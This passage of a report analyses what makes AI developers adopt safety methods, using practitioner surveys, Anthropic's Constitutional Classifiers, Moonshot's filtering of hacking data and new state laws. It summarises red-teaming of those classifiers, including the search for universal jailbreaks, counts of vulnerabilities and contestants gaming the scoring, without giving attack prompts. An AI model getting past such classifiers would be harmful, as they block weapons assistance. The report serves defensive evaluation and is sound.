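None of the pooled studies sampled AI laboratories. Their respondents were mostly managers, employees, consumers and ordinary software developers, so using the findings to advise designers of AI safety methods means extrapolating from other kinds of adopters. Interviews and surveys of people who build AI products provide more direct evidence, and AI companies have published what a few of their safety methods cost.

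### What people who build AI products report

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025, on responsible AI, which includes fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 found that even the people responsible for it often lack the expertise, and more than 100 found that tools and guidelines were too abstract to apply in real projects.

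Practitioners named four things that might persuade their companies to do more: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers, and regulation. A method's designer directly controls only the effort. Deng and colleagues also report that many tools from academic researchers don't fit practitioners' existing workflows, partly because the researchers evaluate the tools in isolation.

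These counts show how common a complaint is, but not how much it affects adoption. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 papers, and only two papers reported controlled experiments. Practitioners who blame a lack of time might not have used the tool even if they had more time. Adoption has risen despite the complaints. Before 2022, few practitioners knew about the free toolkits for testing whether a model is fair, while studies since 2023 describe many who use and adapt them. Regulation and specialist staff increased over the same period, so the rise in adoption may not be due to better tools.

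Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 developers who build software on AI models that others trained, then surveyed another 86. The table shows how many survey respondents agreed that each problem makes it harder to prevent AI failures. The attributes in the second column were not part of the survey and only roughly match the problems.

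| Problem | Closest attribute | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in technical knowledge | Complexity | 86% |
| No suitable benchmarks | Observability | 85% |
| No adequate monitoring systems | Observability | 85% |
| Too few staff | Complexity | 82% |
| Too little money or time | Relative advantage | 74% |
| Safety measures reduce performance | Relative advantage | 64% |

Lost performance comes last, which is surprising given how strongly relative advantage predicts adoption elsewhere. The 95 percent margin of error is about 10 points for the lowest figure and 7 for the highest, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But these developers may care less about performance than a laboratory would, because a laboratory pays for extra computation on every request from millions of users. Nearly half the respondents had one or two years' experience with deep learning, which may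 explain why so many mentioned gaps in knowledge. Every item had majority agreement, so some respondents may have tended to agree regardless of what an item said.

Interviewees' answers about benchmarks suggest that observability deserves more attention than most adoption researchers give it. One interviewee complained that no metric measures whether a model is safe enough. Without such a metric, a team can't show its managers that a safety method has achieved anything.

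### Turning the attributes into measurements

One example is a classifier that screens each request and the model's answer. It estimates how likely they are to be harmful and blocks the exchange if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built one to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Attribute | What to measure | Support |
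|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Attacks blocked, set against extra compute, delay, wrongful refusals and lost capability | Strong |
| Compatibility | Number of existing training and serving systems that need changes | Moderate |
| Complexity | Engineering hours and specialist knowledge needed to install and maintain it | Moderate |
| Trialability | Time and cost of a test on a small model, or of a test that only logs what the classifier would have blocked | Weak |
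| Observability | Whether a safety metric changes within weeks | Weak |

The last column grades the evidence that improving each attribute increases adoption, across all the kinds of adopter studied. Consistent correlations and randomised trials of price support relative advantage. Consistent correlations also support compatibility, as does Facebook's success in moving warnings into code review, but there is no randomised trial. Complexity correlates negatively with adoption on average in the largest collections of data, but the size of the correlation varies greatly and nobody has tested the effect of complexity directly by experiment. The correlations for trialability conflict, and those for observability come from far fewer studies. All five grades would be lower for AI laboratories alone, where the evidence consists of complaints and a few cases.

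These measurements describe the method itself, but the theory concerns how potential adopters perceive it, so a designer needs to know both. Suppose engineers guess that a classifier will take three weeks to install, but an engineer from outside the design team installs it in two days. Demonstrating the installation would then probably increase adoption more than simplifying it further. The tester should come from outside the team because the designers already know how to install it.

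### What the classifier costs

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first generation of classifiers. The researchers invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly any question in a field. Participants could earn up to $15,000 and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

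The team then built a version that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. It required 23.7 percent more compute than running the model without it, and it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The participants had attacked only the prototype, so the version with acceptable compute use and refusal rates did not face the most demanding test.

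*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A *linear probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks every exchange. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations that the model makes anyway. The table compares this system with three others the team tested.

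| System | Compute, with previous generation as 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the extra compute fell from 23.7 percent to roughly 1 percent. The table supports the lower figure, since 3.5 percent of 23.7 is about 0.8. A company that spends $100 million a year running its model would save over $22 million.

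Anthropic also reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. That comparison is less fair because the two classifiers had different rules and settings. In the table, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 to 0.050 percent, and the final system refused more often than two of the alternatives did.

The gain in security is less certain than the saving. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the new system. If the two were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time.

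The same drawbacks can look acceptable or unacceptable depending on the alternative. Sharma and colleagues considered a 23.7 percent increase in compute and a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals compatible with practical use. A year later Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first paper, wrote that these increases had limited the system's viability. By then they had a method with smaller drawbacks to compare it with. A designer should therefore compare a new method with the best existing one as well as with no protection.

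Average refusal rates can also hide differences between groups of users. In the 2025 tests, refusals increased more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic. A company that serves chemists could therefore lose customers over a classifier that a company selling a writing assistant might never notice. Each company needs to know the refusal rate for its own users.

Anthropic both designed and adopted these classifiers, so the case shows which burdens one laboratory worked to reduce, but not whether reducing them would persuade another laboratory to adopt the method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, discusses the same arrangement of a probe that uses little compute followed by a classifier that uses more, which is some sign of wider interest.

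### Fit, effort, trials and visible results

*Compatibility* depends on how the developer delivers answers. Chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that had to read the finished answer would make every user wait. From the start, Sharma and colleagues required their output classifier to work on unfinished answers, so it updates its estimate as each piece of text appears.

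The probe fits some adopters much better than others. A laboratory can read its own model's internal activity, but a firm that rents the model through an online service usually can't. The probe is also trained on one model's activity, so a laboratory would probably have to retrain it for each new release. A separate classifier costs more to run but can screen text from any model. A designer could test compatibility by counting the systems that need changes at installation and again when the model is replaced.

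According to earlier research summarised in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), developers often abandon tools that don't fit their existing practices, however capable the tools are. One remedy is to design the method with its future users. Deng and colleagues found 19 papers that proposed tools for a particular application, field or stage of development, and many of these tools were designed with practitioners. Farsight, for example, helps people spot possible harms while they are writing prompts for a prototype, and its designers worked with ten practitioners. Such tools match real work more closely, but this does not yet show that more companies adopt them.

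*Complexity* can increase for the supplier while it falls for the adopter. Anthropic's second system has more parts than the first, and 15 of the paper's 29 authors worked on its infrastructure or monitoring. A small company could not easily spare that many people, but it could install a ready-made classifier. One developer whom Gao and colleagues interviewed described checking his model's output with Llama Guard, a classifier that anyone can download.

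Installation time alone does not measure a tool's complexity, because people can install a tool quickly and still use it wrongly. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each meant, then used the results to justify their model. Others trusted charts they did not understand and explained away suspicious behaviour. A better test would be to give the tool to new users and count how many choose suitable settings without help.

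Anthropic's second system is a good example of *trialability*. The team ran it on real traffic for a month from December 1, 2025 as a "shadow deployment", in which a system processes live requests without affecting what users receive. The team learned the refusal rate and the running cost before any customer could be wrongly refused.

Such a trial needs a lot of traffic when refusals are rare. To estimate a refusal rate of 0.05 percent to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs about:

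1.96² × 0.0005 × 0.9995 / 0.0001² ≈ 192,000 conversations

A large laboratory handles that many very quickly, but a firm with 1,000 conversations a day would need more than six months. A sample of 5,000 conversations would contain only two or three refusals. A small firm might do better to collect and test the harmless requests most likely to be refused.

A team that tries a method only on a small model might also reject it when it would have worked well at full size. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes, the larger ones were consistently more robust.

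*Observability* is difficult because nobody can count the weapons that a classifier prevented. A developer can instead keep a fixed collection of attacks and record what share the system blocks after every change. In the 2025 tests, this share rose from 14 to 95 percent when the team added classifiers. Searching for new vulnerabilities is too slow for weekly feedback, since more than 1,700 hours of work on the second system produced just one.

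Any such metric can mislead. Participants in the 2025 contest found it easier to exploit the scoring than to defeat the classifier. For example, they obtained very long answers, which earned points for the amount of technical detail even when little of it was useful to an attacker. Someone with relevant expertise should therefore read a sample of the scored answers.

### A developer that accepted a visible cost

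Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, chose a method that made its model perform worse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. A model from DeepSeek, a rival Chinese laboratory, scored 85.7 percent, so removing the material put Moonshot behind DeepSeek on this test.

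This is still consistent with relative advantage being important, because the method was meant to lower the hacking score and the product lost little else. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed the data from both the text the model learned from and the exercises it practised on, and tried to preserve its general programming ability. The released model scored 65.7 percent on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Removing data also adds no compute or delay when someone uses the model.

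Moonshot had fewer alternatives than Anthropic because it planned to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify the model. A developer can't recall weights after people download them, and users could run the model without any classifier that Moonshot put around it. For a company that publishes weights, changing the training is therefore more compatible with the product than screening the model's inputs and outputs.

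Outside pressure may have added to the advantage. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the decision came amid growing fears of AI-assisted hacking. The White House had accused Moonshot in July of using banned chips, and China had just proposed export controls on AI technology for creating malicious software. Moonshot said it made the decision because it did not want an open release to extend the limits of hacking ability. We cannot tell from the public record how much each consideration mattered.

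This uncertainty exposes a weakness in the theory. After a company accepts a cost, an observer can nearly always think of a benefit that explains why, and then no decision could count as evidence against relative advantage. A fair test would need a record of the costs and benefits the company expected before it decided.

The filtering also sacrificed fairly little hacking ability. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33.3 percent on the same test. The new model improved on that score by 47.7 points with the filtering and would have improved by 57.2 without it, so the method removed about a sixth of the increase.

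### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at some laboratories. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's securities filing. If an AI agent can connect a classifier to a company's systems in an afternoon, the engineering hours a safety method requires may become a much smaller obstacle to adoption.

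But writing code is only part of the work. Suppose that adopting a classifier takes 100 hours, 80 on coding and 20 on choosing thresholds and reviewing results. If AI cuts the coding time by 90 percent, the total falls to 28 hours, and the 20 hours of human decisions make up 71 percent of it. A designer might help adopters more by explaining the thresholds clearly than by simplifying the installation.

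AI does not reduce every drawback of a safety method. A classifier uses the same compute and refuses the same harmless questions whether a person or an AI installed it. AI also speeds up work on new features, which competes with safety work for people's attention, so safety could remain a low priority even if it takes less time.

Easier installation may even lead to worse use. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) examines how AI coding assistants affect developers' attention to security, based on 15 interviews. Its categories of behaviour include accepting AI-written code with minimal review, becoming less vigilant because of reliance on AI suggestions, and keeping the same security habits as before. So few interviews can't show how common each pattern is, but they point to the risk that a team could have a working classifier that nobody on the team understands, which a count of installations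 would not reveal.

No study has tested whether complexity is less of a barrier to adoption when AI writes the code. A laboratory could have some teams install a method with an AI agent's help and others install the same method without it, then compare how many teams finish and how many choose suitable settings.

### When the law requires it

The theory mainly concerns people who are free to refuse an innovation, but some safety practices will soon be compulsory. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 will require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits of such developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

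When every developer has to follow a practice, its attributes can't predict who adopts it, because adoption no longer varies. They may still predict how well developers carry it out. A company required to use a classifier could set the threshold so high that it almost never blocks anything. This would avoid nearly all wrongful refusals but give up nearly all the protection, and the company would still count as having adopted the classifier. The more customers a company loses because of its classifier, the more tempted it will be to do this.

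Research on responsible AI supports the concern. Deng and colleagues describe studies in finance, human resources and healthcare, where organisations often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise, and the testing remained improvised. Practitioners elsewhere feared that their documentation and evaluations were turning into box-ticking.

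Pressure from an employer doesn't make use uniform either. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025) is based on interviews with 54 developers, in 27 pairs from different teams, at a large software company that heavily promoted generative AI tools. The researchers wanted to compare frequent and infrequent users in similar settings, and they found both despite the promotion. Promotion is weaker than a legal duty, but the case suggests that a high official adoption rate can hide large differences in use.

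Regulation can also help people use a method better by bringing in money and staff. Practitioners told researchers that they cited legal risk to persuade managers to invest in responsible AI, and Deng and colleagues found that this worked especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. A requirement can therefore relieve the shortage of resources that made people reluctant to adopt a practice, as well as forcing them to adopt it.

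Many safety practices remain voluntary. At least 12 companies have published or announced frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), but many of the measures in them are optional. Companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on showing where content came from, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting their models' weights from theft. Observability might explain the difference, since outsiders can look for a watermark but can't easily inspect a company's security. Companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, so some may have done more than researchers could confirm.

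The New York and Illinois duties cover frameworks, reports and audits, so developers still choose between specific techniques, and the five attributes could still influence that choice. If a technique becomes compulsory, a designer or auditor should measure how well developers use it rather than whether they adopt it. For a classifier, the measures could include the share of traffic it screens, the share of test attacks it blocks at the settings in use, and how long a person takes to review a flagged exchange.

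### Whether designing for adoption favours weak methods

Designers who aim for adoption may end up with methods that are popular because they do very little. A five-minute checklist probably won't stop a determined attacker. Moonshot's filtering left most of its model's new hacking ability in place, and Anthropic's most heavily tested prototype was far too disruptive to release.

Comparisons of existing products provide some support for this objection. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested several filters for AI models and concluded that greater safety inevitably reduces usability. A designer who considered only speed would have chosen a small filter that took 0.038 seconds per request over one based on the large model GPT-4o, which took 0.966 seconds, about 25 times as long. But the small filter was less accurate. On five sets of prompts that tested whether the filters interfered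 with ordinary use, its accuracy score ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, while the larger one's ranged from 0.87 to nearly 1.

But a method also achieves nothing if developers don't use it. A simple formula combines both concerns:

benefit = effect × adoption × correct use

Here the effect is the share of harm that the method prevents when someone uses it correctly. Adoption is the share of the total risk that comes from developers who adopt the method, so a laboratory with a very dangerous model counts for more than a small firm. Correct use is the share of the adopters' risk to which they apply the method correctly.

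Suppose an easy classifier prevents 60 percent of harm and a harder one prevents 95 percent. These figures and the ones below are invented to show how the result can change.

| Method and situation | Effect | Adoption | Correct use | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy method | 60% | 80% | 90% | 43% |
| Hard method, few adopters | 95% | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| Hard method, many adopters | 95% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
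| Hard method, required and used well | 95% | 100% | 70% | 67% |
| Hard method, required but used badly | 95% | 100% | 40% | 38% |

With few adopters, the harder method achieves less than half as much as the easy one, despite being much more effective. To do better, it needs an adoption rate above:

0.432 / (0.95 × 0.70) = 65 percent

A legal requirement could achieve that, but only if developers also use the method correctly. Even with full adoption, the harder method does worse than the easier one if correct use falls below about 45 percent.

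The harder method can also win with few adopters if attackers keep trying. Suppose the percentages are the chance of blocking each attempt, and an attacker makes ten independent attempts. The easy classifier would block all ten only 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰), and the harder one 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). With the adoption and use from the first two rows, the benefits become:

- easy method: 0.006 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.4 percent
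- hard method: 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 13 percent

The harder method now achieves about 30 times as much. The true gap would be smaller, because real attempts resemble one another and a developer can ban someone after several failures. Attackers might also move to a developer that doesn't use the harder method, so it would help less while few developers used it. The original comparison is more realistic for accidental harm, where nobody is trying to get around the classifier. A designer therefore has to measure how well a method works on the specific threat it is meant to stop.

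A safety method can sometimes be both easy to use and effective. Anthropic's second classifier used over 96 percent less compute than the previous generation, and attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities per attempt, although this may be due to chance. The team began with strong protection and then looked for ways to provide it with less compute. Other designers could likewise set a minimum level of protection first, then choose the method that meets it with the least cost and disruption.
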